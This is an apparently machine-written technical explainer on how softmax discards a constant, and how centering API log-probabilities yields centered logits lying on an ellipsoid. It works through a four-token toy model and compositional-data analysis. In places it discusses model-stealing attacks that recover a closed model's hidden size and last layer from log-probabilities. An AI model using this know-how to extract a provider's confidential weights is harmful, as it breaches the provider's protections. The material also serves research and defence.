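# Recovering logits from API log-probabilities: softmax invariance, centering and the ellipsoid constraint

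## How a language model turns a hidden state into log-probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next fragment. It computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each fragment. Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text and receive the model's reply. These APIs don't return logits, and at most they return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities. Each log-probability differs from its logit by an unknown number that is the same for every fragment.

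Softmax loses little information about the logits, because subtracting the mean from a complete set of log-probabilities gives the logits with their own mean subtracted. These centered logits satisfy linear equations that come from the model's last matrix and one quadratic equation that comes from its last normalization layer. They therefore lie on an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere, here in thousands of dimensions), which can be used to identify the model that produced an output and, with considerable effort, to recover part of that model's last layer.

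### Tokens and the vocabulary

Language models read and write tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, includes an example in which a word and part of that word are both tokens. When the model was asked to categorize a headline about a local mayor, it put nearly all its probability on the token "Politics", and the next most likely token was "Polit".

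The vocabulary is the fixed list of a model's tokens, and v is its size. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) puts v at 32,000 for Meta's original LLaMA models and at about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Newer vocabularies tend to be larger.

A model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes v logits and turns them into v probabilities. The software then picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Everything that follows concerns a single step.

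At each step, a stack of layers, usually transformer layers, condenses the text so far into a vector x of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden size, or width. The details of these layers don't matter here, because all the geometry comes from the two operations that remain after them, a normalization and a multiplication by a matrix.

### The final normalization

A normalization layer rescales a vector to a standard size. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older of the two common versions to make training faster and more stable. LayerNorm, as everyone now calls it, first subtracts from x the mean μ of its d entries and then divides by their standard deviation σ:

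LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The scale γ and the shift β are vectors of d numbers that are learned in training and then fixed for every input. The small positive constant ε, typically around 10⁻⁵, prevents division by zero.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little. Their version, RMSNorm, leaves that step out and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

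RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean(x²) + ε) + β

Here mean(x²) is the average of the d squared entries. When the entries of x already average zero, the two formulas agree. In Zhang and Sennrich's experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. RMSNorm has since become the usual choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) even states that all modern language models use it, and gives Llama, Mistral and Qwen as examples.

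That guide writes RMSNorm without the shift β, which matches practice. Carlini and colleagues found no shift terms in the open models that use RMSNorm. Their counterexample was Gopher, a DeepMind model whose design is public but whose weights are not. The formula can still keep β, so that one expression covers both kinds of normalization.

Most importantly, both formulas fix the length of the vector if we ignore ε, γ and β. RMSNorm divides each entry by the root mean square, so the d squared entries of the result average exactly 1 and sum to d. The length of the result is therefore √d for any x. LayerNorm also produces a vector of length √d, but its entries sum to zero as well. With either formula, inputs that point in the same direction but differ in length give the same result.

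A length of √d is awkward to carry around. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, therefore divide by √d as well and write x̂ for the resulting vector of length 1. This changes nothing in the model, since γ can absorb the factor √d. The output of the normalization layer is then

γ ⊙ x̂ + β

and this vector of d numbers is the hidden state, the last internal vector of the model. The fixed length belongs to x̂. The hidden state itself can vary in length, because γ stretches some directions more than others and β moves the whole thing away from the origin.

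The constant ε makes the denominator slightly too large, so the length of x̂ is slightly less than 1. Finlayson and colleagues measured the lengths in two trained models, one with d = 64 and one with d = 4,096. In both, the lengths cluster just below 1, more tightly in the larger model. For models of commercial size, treating the length as exactly 1 is a good approximation.

How useful this is depends on how many models end with a normalization layer. Carlini and colleagues report that almost all language models with a published architecture apply LayerNorm or RMSNorm immediately before the last matrix. We can only infer that closed commercial models do the same, since their architectures are unpublished, but the inference is fairly safe.

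### Output matrix, logits and softmax

The last matrix, W, has v rows and d columns. Each row belongs to one token. Multiplying W by the hidden state gives the vector z of all v logits:

z = W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β)

The model computes a token's logit by multiplying each entry of the token's row by the matching entry of the hidden state and adding the products. The logit is large when the row and the hidden state point in similar directions. A logit can be any real number.

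The vocabulary size v is much larger than the hidden size d. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, v is 128,256 and d is 8,192, so W has about 1.05 billion entries. All 128,256 logits are computed from only 8,192 numbers, so they cannot all vary independently.

Carlini and colleagues call the output matrix W the "embedding projection matrix". Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta call it the "softmax matrix" in their 2024 paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, and the "unembedding matrix" in their 2025 paper. The letters d and v used here follow Finlayson and colleagues, while Carlini and colleagues write h for d and l for v. The letter ℓ stands for the logits in the 2024 paper, but for the log-probabilities in the 2025 paper and here.

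Logits are not yet probabilities, which must be positive and sum to 1. The softmax function does the conversion. It exponentiates every logit, which makes them all positive, and divides each result by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zᵥ))

The natural logarithm of pᵢ is the log-probability, or logprob, of token i. Taking the logarithm of the fraction turns the division into a subtraction:

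ℓᵢ = zᵢ − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zᵥ))

The vector of all v log-probabilities is ℓ. The subtracted term depends on every logit but is the same for every token, so ℓ is z with that term subtracted from every entry.

A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and anything less certain is negative. In another example from OpenAI's recipe, the model classified a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. It gave "Art" a log-probability of −0.028, which is a probability of 97.2 percent, and "Sports" −4.278, or 1.4 percent. Programmers like the logarithmic form partly because it turns products into sums, so adding the log-probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the log-probability of the sentence.

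### What an API user sees

Users of a commercial model receive the generated text and, if the provider allows it, a few log-probabilities per token. OpenAI's chat API reference page, *Create chat completion*, describes a setting that returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position with their log-probabilities, out of a full vector of perhaps 100,000. As of 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the full vector of logits. A user can often recover the missing log-probabilities through repeated queries if the API also has a logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens.

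The list is short partly because full outputs are large and expensive to send, as Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2024. With Llama 3's vocabulary and four bytes per number, each generated token would come with half a megabyte of data. They suspected that providers also want to prevent distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Full outputs carry a lot of information that a competitor can use for this.

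Recovering logits requires a model that exposes log-probabilities, and access to them has become uneven. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must omit the log-probability settings unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that option, so they return no log-probabilities, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In a later post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, one user reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash return none, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still does. This is a single report, but it is consistent with the restrictions at OpenAI.

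No commercial API returns the hidden state, the output matrix W, the learned vectors γ and β, or the hidden size d. Providers of closed models treat all of these as confidential. Carlini and colleagues quote OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which withholds the model's architecture and size and cites competition and safety as reasons. The hidden size is competitively sensitive because wider transformers tend to have more parameters, and the parameter count gives a rough idea of what the model cost to train and run. The safety concern is that attackers who know more about a model's internals can attack it more easily.

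It is less clear how much harm a leak of d or W would do by itself. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the last layer, and worried more about later attacks that might build on it. OpenAI evidently cared about the hidden size, because it let them publish the figure for three older models but asked them to withhold it for its gpt-3.5-turbo models.

### A toy model with four tokens

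A toy model with v = 4 and d = 2 is small enough to compute by hand and still has every part described above. It uses RMSNorm with every entry of γ equal to 1, every entry of β equal to 0, and ε left out. Its output matrix W has the rows (3, 1), (1, 2), (−1, 0) and (1, 1).

Suppose that for some prompt the stack of layers produces x = (3, 4). The squared entries are 9 and 16 and their mean is 12.5, so the root mean square is about 3.536. Dividing by it gives (0.849, 1.131), a vector of length √2, as it should be for d = 2. Dividing by √2 as well gives

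x̂ = (0.6, 0.8)

which has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Starting from (30, 40) would have led to the same x̂. With ε = 10⁻⁵ in the denominator, the length would fall short of 1 by less than one part in a million. Only for a tiny x would the difference be visible: (0.003, 0.004) would come out with a length of about 0.75.

γ and β have no effect in this model, so the hidden state equals x̂. The first logit is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and the other three are computed the same way.

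| Token | Row of W | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability | Log-probability ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 13.464 | 0.497 | −0.699 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 9.025 | 0.333 | −1.099 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | 0.549 | 0.020 | −3.899 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 4.055 | 0.150 | −1.899 |

The exponentials add up to 27.093, and the natural logarithm of that sum is about 3.299. Each log-probability is its logit minus 3.299.

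LayerNorm would not work in the toy model, because the hidden state has only two entries. Subtracting their mean always leaves a number and its negative, so (3, 4) becomes (−0.5, 0.5). Dividing by the standard deviation then gives (−1, 1) or (1, −1), or zero if the entries were equal, so the model could produce at most three different outputs. A real model with LayerNorm also loses one dimension, but of a hidden state with thousands.

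Different prompts give different vectors x̂, all of length 1, and so different rows of four log-probabilities. If an API returned all four for the prompt above, the customer would have −0.699, −1.099, −3.899 and −1.899, but would not know W, x̂ or even that d is 2. The customer would not know the 3.299 either, so could not add it to each number to get the logits.

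## The additive constant that softmax removes

Softmax gives exactly the same probabilities when we add the same number to every logit, so more queries would not give the toy model's customer the missing 3.299.

### What the probabilities determine

Let **1** stand for the vector of v ones, so that z + c**1** is z with the number c added to every logit. Exponentiating turns the added c into a factor eᶜ:

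exp(zᵢ + c) / (exp(z₁ + c) + … + exp(zᵥ + c)) = eᶜ exp(zᵢ) / (eᶜ (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zᵥ)))

Adding c to every logit multiplies each exponential and their sum by e^c. The factor cancels, so softmax(z + c**1**) = softmax(z). For example, adding 10 to the toy logits gives 12.6, 12.2, 9.4 and 11.4. Each exponential and their sum grow by a factor of about 22,026, so the first token's probability stays at 0.497. Geometrically, softmax maps all logit vectors on a line parallel to **1** to the same probabilities, as Finlayson and colleagues (2024) illustrate.

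The converse also holds: two logit vectors with the same probabilities differ by a constant and by nothing else. To see this, divide the probability of token i by the probability of token j. The denominators cancel:

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)

If another logit vector z′ gives the same probabilities, it gives the same ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens i and j, so z′ᵢ − z′ⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ. Rearranging gives z′ᵢ − zᵢ = z′ⱼ − zⱼ. The two vectors therefore differ by the same number c at every token, and z′ = z + c**1**. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) contains this proof. *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) proves the same result with linear algebra. For given probabilities, the exponentials of the logits solve a set of linear equations whose solutions are all multiples of one vector. Multiplying the exponentials by a positive number is the same as adding its logarithm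 to every logit.

The probabilities determine every difference between two logits, but not the logits themselves. In the toy model, token 1 exceeds token 2 by 0.4 in both logit and log-probability. Carlini and colleagues call these relative values "the best we can hope for", and they choose a value for the constant in their attacks. One attack sets the logit of a reference token to 0. With token 1 as the reference, the toy model's recovered logits would be 0, −0.4, −3.2 and −1.2. Another attack requires the exponentials of the logits to sum to 1, which makes the recovered values equal to the log-probabilities.

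### The log normalizer

Subtracting the log normalizer, L = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zᵥ)), from each logit gives its log-probability, so ℓ = z − L**1**. The sum inside the logarithm is at least its largest term and at most v times that term, so L lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log v. In the toy model, that range is 2.6 to 3.986.

Averaging the entries on both sides gives

mean(ℓ) = mean(z) − L

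An observer who has all v log-probabilities can compute the left side. In the toy model, the mean logit is 1.4 and L is 3.299, so the four log-probabilities average 1.4 − 3.299 = −1.899. But the observer can't recover the mean logit and L from this average, because adding c to every logit raises both by c. The same −1.899 could come from 0 − 1.899 or 11.4 − 13.299.

The difference still reflects how uneven the probabilities are, but not how large the logits were. If all tokens were equally likely, the mean log-probability would be −log v, or −1.386 in the toy model, and it falls further below that as the probabilities become more uneven.

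### The mean row of W

The missing constant corresponds to m, the average of the v rows of the weight matrix W. Each logit is the dot product of a row of W with the hidden state h, so the mean logit is m·h. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) bases its method on this identity. In the toy model, m = (1, 1).

Adding the same vector u of d numbers to every row of W changes every logit by u·h. This amount varies with the prompt, since h does, but for any one prompt it is the same for all tokens, so softmax removes it. Adding (2, 5) to the toy rows gives (5, 6), (3, 7), (1, 5) and (3, 6). For h = (0.6, 0.8), the logits become 7.8, 7.4, 4.6 and 6.6. Each is 5.2 higher than before, and the probabilities are unchanged.

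No set of queries can therefore reveal the mean row of W. A logit bias doesn't help, because the API adds it to the shifted logits just as it would to the original ones. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the mean row contains 8,192 numbers that an outsider can't recover, and the rest of W has other ambiguities.

Theorists who study what data can reveal about a model treat this ambiguity as harmless. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that subtracting the mean row leaves all probabilities unchanged, and conclude that only the differences between rows matter. They then assume that the mean row is zero, as does *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026).

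The claim about queries has two exceptions. One is weight tying, in which a model uses the same matrix as W and as the table that turns input tokens into vectors. In such a model, adding u to every row also changes the input to the first layer, which can change the probabilities. An attacker would have to trace that effect back through all the layers, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last one.

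The other exception is logit soft-capping, which Google's Gemma 2 models use. Stollenwerk and colleagues write the capped logit as c·tanh(z/c), where z is the original logit and c is 30 by default, which keeps the result between −30 and 30. The function compresses large values more than small ones, so adding a constant to every logit changes the probabilities if it is added before the cap, but not if it is added after.

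### Recovering the constant with W in hand

Someone who holds W can recover the constant. Let CW be W with its mean row subtracted from every row. Multiplying it by the hidden state gives the centered logits:

CW h = z − mean(z)**1**

Anyone with a full set of log-probabilities can compute the right side, which leaves v equations for the d unknown entries of h. These have only one solution if CW has full column rank, meaning that it maps only the zero vector to zero. Anyone who also knows W can then multiply h by the mean row of W to get the mean logit, and subtract the mean log-probability to get L.

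In the toy model, the rows of CW are (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 0), and the centered logits are 1.2, 0.8, −2.0 and 0. The first row gives 2h₁ = 1.2 and the second gives h₂ = 0.8, so h = (0.6, 0.8). The mean logit is (1, 1)·(0.6, 0.8) = 1.4, so the number the customer lacked is L = 1.4 + 1.899 = 3.299.

Solving for h correctly requires CW rather than W. The best fit of W to the centered logits is h = (0.6, −0.133), which is wrong and would put the mean logit at 0.467.

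The rank condition also matters. Suppose the toy matrix had the rows (3, 1), (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The second entry of h would then add the same amount to all four logits. The hidden states (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both have length 1 and would produce identical probabilities, although their mean logits are 1.4 and −0.2. Even someone who knew W couldn't tell from the probabilities which hidden state had produced them.

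A large model is unlikely to have this problem, since some combination of W's columns would have to take exactly the same value for a hundred thousand tokens. Stollenwerk and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that the rows of W spread almost evenly in all directions around their mean, so CW is not close to zero in any direction.

Only a model's developers and people who have downloaded its weights can do this calculation. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of inversion to check whether an output came from a given model. An attacker who has reconstructed W from log-probabilities can't use it to find the constant, because the mean row of the reconstruction depends on the value the attacker chose for the constant.

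### Energy scores

L can be useful in its own right. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses it to detect inputs unlike a model's training data. The paper studies image classifiers, which turn logits into probabilities the same way language models do. In its standard form, the paper's energy score is −L, and a high energy marks an input as unusual.

In one example, a classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles gave a top probability of 1.0 for one such photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number. It was nearly as confident about the house number, which fitted none of its categories. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 for the photograph and −7.11 for the house number. The logarithm of the top probability is the largest logit minus L, so a constant added to every logit cancels out.

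Liu and colleagues then compared the two scores on six sets of unusual images. With thresholds set to accept 95 percent of ordinary images, the top probability accepted an average of 51 percent of the unusual ones, and the energy score accepted 33 percent. The energy score's advantage was much smaller on a standard measure that covers all thresholds, at 91.9 percent versus 90.9 percent.

Later evidence is mixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared scores on three image models and found that the energy score worked best for one, the largest logit for another and the top probability for the third. Energy remains a standard method, and the introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) teaches it. However, that text states that unusual inputs usually get lower energy, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found with the same formula.

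Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is tied in theory to how common an input is in the training data. Softmax invariance weakens that argument, because adding the same function of the input to every logit of a trained classifier can change the energies arbitrarily without changing the probabilities or the training loss. The loss therefore doesn't guarantee that energy detects unusual inputs, and if energy does detect them, it is because of how networks happen to train.

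Log-probabilities discard any signal in L. A customer can still compute the top probability from them, but not the energy or the largest logit. These results come from image classifiers, so they don't show how much useful signal a language model's customers lose.

### Why training leaves the constant loose

Language models learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log-probability of the token that came next. If that token is t, the loss is L − zₜ. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p − y, where y is 1 for token t and 0 for all others. The entries of p and y each sum to 1, so the gradient sums to zero. If token 1 is the correct one in the toy model, the gradient is −0.503, 0.333, 0.020 and 0.150. The loss pushes the first logit up and the others down by the same total amount, so it does not push the mean of the logits in either direction.

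*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradients for the rows of the weight matrix W also sum to zero, so plain gradient descent would leave the mean row at its initial value. But most developers use Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its past gradients. This measure differs between common and rare tokens, so the steps no longer cancel and the mean row drifts.

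The drift is harmful only because computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example with eleven tokens, one with a logit of 128.5 and ten with 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142. BF16, the 16-bit number format common in training, has no value between 128 and 129, so it rounds 128.5 to 128 and the probability drops to 0.091. If the logits were 0.5 and 0, there would be no error.

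Chen and colleagues tested whether rounding explains why some training runs collapse late. They trained 28-million-parameter models on about 28 times the usual number of tokens and varied the precision of the last matrix. Runs entirely in 16 bits failed first, and runs with weights stored in 32 bits but calculations in 16 failed later. Runs fully in 32 bits stayed stable, even though their logits also grew. The models were small and the learning rates higher than normal, so large models may also collapse for other reasons.

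### How developers pin it down

The most common remedy is z-loss, which Google introduced with PaLM in 2022. It adds a penalty of λL² to the loss, usually with λ = 0.0001. The gradient of this penalty does not sum to zero, so unlike the cross-entropy gradient, it acts on the constant. Even a small λ can be enough, because shifting all the logits together leaves cross-entropy unchanged.

The z-loss penalty is smallest at L = 0, where the logits equal the log-probabilities. The mean logit is then negative rather than zero, because the mean log-probability is always at or below −log v. Stollenwerk and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, for which −log v is about −10.8, and measured negative mean logits under z-loss. They list the Allen Institute's OLMo models and Meta's Chameleon among the models trained with z-loss. According to Chen and colleagues, the latest recipe of Marin, an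 open training project, still includes z-loss and does substantially worse without it.

Stollenwerk and colleagues propose removing the drift directly with μ-centering, which subtracts the mean row of W from every row after each training step. This makes the mean logit exactly zero for every input. A gentler version, μ-loss, penalizes the squared length of the mean row. They tested these remedies on models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates. For the largest model without weight tying, the loss exceeded its best value by 0.41 on average with no remedy, 0.11 with z-loss, 0.07 with soft-capping and 0.06 with either μ-centering or μ-loss.

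Chen and colleagues suggest using gradient descent with momentum for the last matrix only, since it is a simpler optimizer whose steps still sum to zero over the rows. This method, z-loss and μ-centering all worked in their tests and kept the rounding error small.

A customer who knew that a provider used μ-centering could recover the model's actual logits by centering the log-probabilities. If the provider used z-loss, the log-probabilities themselves would be a fair approximation of the logits. But a customer can't tell from the outputs whether the mean row is zero, since subtracting it changes no probability, so the provider would have to disclose this.

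## Centering log-probabilities to obtain centered logits

An observer who has all v log-probabilities can't find the constant L, but can cancel it by subtracting the mean log-probability from each one.

### The centering matrix

Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so multiplication by a matrix can carry it out:

C = I − **11**ᵀ/v

I is the identity matrix, and **11**ᵀ is the v × v matrix of ones. Multiplying a vector by **11**ᵀ/v replaces each entry with the mean of all the entries, so multiplying by C subtracts that mean from each entry. In the toy model, C has 3/4 along the diagonal and −1/4 everywhere else. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) write the matrix as I − 1/v, where the 1 must mean the matrix of ones.

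The mean of v ones is 1, so C**1** = 0. A centered vector already has mean zero, so centering it again changes nothing, and CC = C. The second property also follows from the algebra, because **1**ᵀ**1** = v:

CC = I − 2 **11**ᵀ/v + **1**(**1**ᵀ**1**)**1**ᵀ/v² = I − **11**ᵀ/v = C

Since ℓ = z − L**1**, the main result takes one line:

Cℓ = C(z − L**1**) = Cz − L C**1** = Cz

The toy logits 2.6, 2.2, −0.6 and 1.4 have a mean of 1.4, and subtracting it gives (1.2, 0.8, −2.0, 0). The log-probabilities −0.699, −1.099, −3.899 and −1.899 have a mean of −1.899, and subtracting it gives the same vector. The customer can center the log-probabilities without knowing W, the hidden state or d.

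Centering the log-probabilities gives the centered logits, not the original ones, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the log-probabilities unchanged. Finlayson and colleagues write in their main text that centering "makes recovering logits from logprobs possible", but they assume there that the logits already have mean zero. They state in their appendix that the original logits cannot be recovered.

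A centered logit compares a token's probability with the geometric mean of the probabilities across the whole vocabulary. This geometric mean is the exponential of the mean log-probability, and it is 0.150 in the toy model. Token 1 has a centered logit of 1.2, so its probability is e^1.2 = 3.32 times the geometric mean. Token 4 has a centered logit of 0 because its probability equals the geometric mean.

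### Three ways to fix the constant

Statisticians did this calculation long before language models existed. They call the shares of a whole, such as the proportions of minerals in a rock, compositional data. A language model's probabilities are a composition with v parts. *Aitchison’s Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* (2022) recounts that John Aitchison founded the modern treatment with a paper read to the Royal Statistical Society in January 1982.

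Compositions carry no information about absolute amounts. In a later lecture, *Compositional Data Analysis*, Aitchison gives the example of a planter that contains water, soil and seed in the proportions 3:2:1 one evening and 6:2:1 the next morning. Rain might have doubled the water from 18 to 36 kilograms, or wind might have blown away half of the soil and half of the seed. Either event would produce the same proportions. The exponentials of the logits correspond to the masses in kilograms, and L is the logarithm of the sum of those exponentials.

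Aitchison's remedy was to work with logarithms of ratios. The centered log-ratio, or clr, divides each share by the geometric mean of all the shares before taking the logarithm:

clr(p)ᵢ = log(pᵢ / (p₁ × … × pᵥ)^(1/v)) = ℓᵢ − mean(ℓ)

This is the same as Cℓ. The additive log-ratio, or alr, divides by the share of one chosen part r instead:

alr(p)ᵢ = log(pᵢ / pᵣ) = ℓᵢ − ℓᵣ

The entry for r is always 0, and statisticians usually leave it out. The log-probabilities follow a third rule, that their exponentials must sum to 1.

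| Rule | Number subtracted from each toy logit | Result | Linear in the logits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean is zero (clr) | 1.4, the mean logit | 1.2, 0.8, −2.0, 0 | Yes |
| Token 1 is zero (alr) | 2.6, the logit of token 1 | 0, −0.4, −3.2, −1.2 | Yes |
| Probabilities sum to one (ℓ) | 3.299, the log normalizer L | −0.699, −1.099, −3.899, −1.899 | No |

The three results differ only by a constant, so applying one rule to the result of another converts between them. For example, the alr values in the table have a mean of −1.2, and subtracting it from each value gives the centered logits. Exponentiating the centered logits gives 3.320, 2.226, 0.135 and 1, which sum to 6.681. Subtracting the logarithm of that sum, 1.899, from each centered logit gives the log-probabilities.

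Greenacre (2021), in *Compositional data analysis*, writes the centering matrix more generally as I − **1**cᵀ, where c is a list of positive weights that sum to 1. This matrix subtracts a weighted mean. Equal weights give C, and the limit where all the weight falls on one token gives the alr. For any fixed weights, the operation is linear and cancels L.

No such matrix produces the log-probabilities, because L depends on the logits through exponentials and a logarithm. If every toy logit doubles, the centered logits double to 2.4, 1.6, −4.0 and 0. The log-probability of token 1 goes from −0.699 to −0.433, whereas a linear map would have doubled it to −1.40. The logits are linear in the hidden state, so the centered logits are too, as Cz = CWh, and so are the alr values. The log-probabilities lie on a curved surface, even when the logits fill a flat one.

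Either linear rule would work for an attack, but errors spread differently under each. An error in the log-probability of the reference token shifts every alr value by the full amount. Under the clr, an error e in one token's log-probability shifts every other token's value by only e/v. The clr also doesn't require choosing a reference, an advantage that *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026) stresses.

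Changing the reference also changes the vector's length. The toy vector has length 2.47 when centered, 3.44 with token 1 as the reference and 4.70 with token 3. Aitchison defined the distance between two compositions as the Euclidean distance between their clr vectors, so the clr preserves this distance by definition.

The clr's v numbers always sum to zero, so one of them is redundant. *Energy Based Equality of Distributions Testing for Compositional Data* (2024) removes the redundancy by multiplying the clr vector by a matrix with v − 1 perpendicular rows of length 1. This turns the toy vector into (0.283, 2.449, 0), which has the same length of 2.47. Aitchison thought complaints about the redundancy "more fussy than real", since standard matrix methods can handle it. The redundancy hardly matters for language models, because their centered outputs span far fewer than v − 1 dimensions.

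### Why softmax becomes one-to-one

The set of all probability distributions over v tokens is the probability simplex. For three tokens, it is a triangle. The ordinary sum of two distributions is not a distribution, because its entries add up to 2. Aitchison instead used perturbation, written ⊕, which multiplies two distributions entry by entry and divides by the total, and powering, written ⊗, which raises each probability to the same power and again divides by the total. With these as addition and scaling, the distributions without zero entries form a vector space whose zero vector is the uniform distribution.

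Two common API settings perform these operations. A logit bias of b is a perturbation, because it multiplies a token's probability by eᵇ before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The temperature setting divides all the logits by a number T, which raises the probabilities to the power 1/T before the same rescaling. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy probabilities become 0.649, 0.291, 0.001 and 0.059. If an API reports log-probabilities after applying these settings, centering them gives the centered logits with the bias and temperature applied.

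*How the Simplex is a Vector Space* (Leinster, 2016) explains where this structure comes from. Taking logarithms turns a list of v positive numbers into a vector and multiplication into addition, so rescaling the list adds the same constant to every entry of the vector. If we treat all rescalings of a list as the same object, each line parallel to **1** becomes a single point, and the resulting space has v − 1 dimensions. Each set of rescalings contains one probability distribution, the list that sums to 1.

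In this vector space, softmax is linear. Finlayson, in *The Softmax Function is Linear*, reports that most respondents to a Twitter poll refused to believe it, but the proof is short. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, and the exponential of au is the exponential of u to the power a. After division by the totals, this gives

softmax(u + w) = softmax(u) ⊕ softmax(w)

softmax(au) = a ⊗ softmax(u)

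An observer who receives slightly different answers to the same query should average the log-probabilities. Averaging the probabilities does not average the centered logits, because softmax is nonlinear under ordinary addition of probabilities.

A linear map is one-to-one exactly when it sends only the zero vector to zero. Softmax sends every multiple of **1** to the uniform distribution, which is the zero of the simplex, so it is not one-to-one on all logit vectors. The only multiple of **1** with mean zero is the zero vector, so softmax is one-to-one on centered logits. It also reaches every distribution without zeros, since softmax(clr(p)) = p. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) use this correspondence to move a model's outputs from the simplex to ordinary vectors and back.

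### What goes wrong in practice

Centering requires the log-probability of every token. An API that returns 20 out of 100,000 gives only 0.02 percent of the terms in the mean. Each missing token is unlikely, but its log-probability counts as much in the mean as that of the most likely token. If exactly one token is missing, its probability is one minus the sum of the others. If more are missing, this subtraction gives only their total probability, which only loosely constrains the mean of their log-probabilities.

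Suppose the toy API returned only the three most likely tokens, 1, 2 and 4. Subtracting the mean of their log-probabilities, −1.232, gives 0.533, 0.133 and −0.667, which are each 0.667 lower than the correct centered logits of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.

Zeros are worse, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Softmax never produces an exact zero from finite logits, but software can, by rounding a tiny probability down or by discarding unlikely tokens before it reports the rest. *The chiPower transformation* (2022) calls zeros the main disadvantage of log-ratio methods and notes that statisticians have proposed many ways to replace them. An attacker gains little from these replacements, since each is a guess that affects every centered value. If the toy API cut token 3 to zero and rescaled the rest, and the customer replaced the zero with 0.001, the centered values would be 1.957, 1.557, −4.272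 and 0.757, all of which are wrong.

Rounding causes less error if the API rounds the log-probabilities rather than the probabilities. If each log-probability is within δ of its true value, the error in each centered logit is at most 2δ, and usually closer to δ because the errors in the mean largely cancel. Rounding the probabilities causes larger errors for unlikely tokens. With the toy probabilities rounded to three decimals, centering gives 1.203, 0.802, −2.010 and 0.005, and the least likely token has the largest error. A probability reported as 0.00002 could be anywhere from 0.000015 to 0.000025, so its logarithm could vary by 0.51.

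The easiest mistake to overlook is taking the mean over a different set of tokens for each prompt. This can happen with lists of the most likely tokens, because those tokens change with the prompt. A second toy prompt with the hidden state (−0.6, 0.8) has logits of −1.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, so the three most likely tokens are now 2, 3 and 4. Token 2 has a centered logit of 0.8 for both prompts when the mean is taken over the full vocabulary, but centering each list separately gives 0.133 for the first prompt and 0.4 for the second. Values centered this way do not fit one linear equation in the hidden state, because the matrix changes with the list.

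### Centering on a fixed subset

In each of these examples with missing or deleted tokens, the differences between the remaining tokens stayed correct. Tokens 1 and 2 were always 0.4 apart, because subtracting one log-probability from another cancels L, whatever happens to the other tokens.

Aitchison made this property a principle of compositional analysis called subcompositional coherence. Under this principle, two scientists who measure different sets of parts should agree about the parts they share. In Greenacre's example, Belgium spent 35.8 percent of a four-item government budget on health and 29.0 percent on education. Adding a fifth item would lower both percentages, but health spending would remain about 1.23 times education spending.

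An observer can therefore choose a fixed set of m tokens and center on those alone. Let ℓ_S and z_S be the log-probabilities and logits of the chosen tokens, and let C_S be the m × m centering matrix. The earlier proof carries over unchanged:

C_S ℓ_S = C_S z_S

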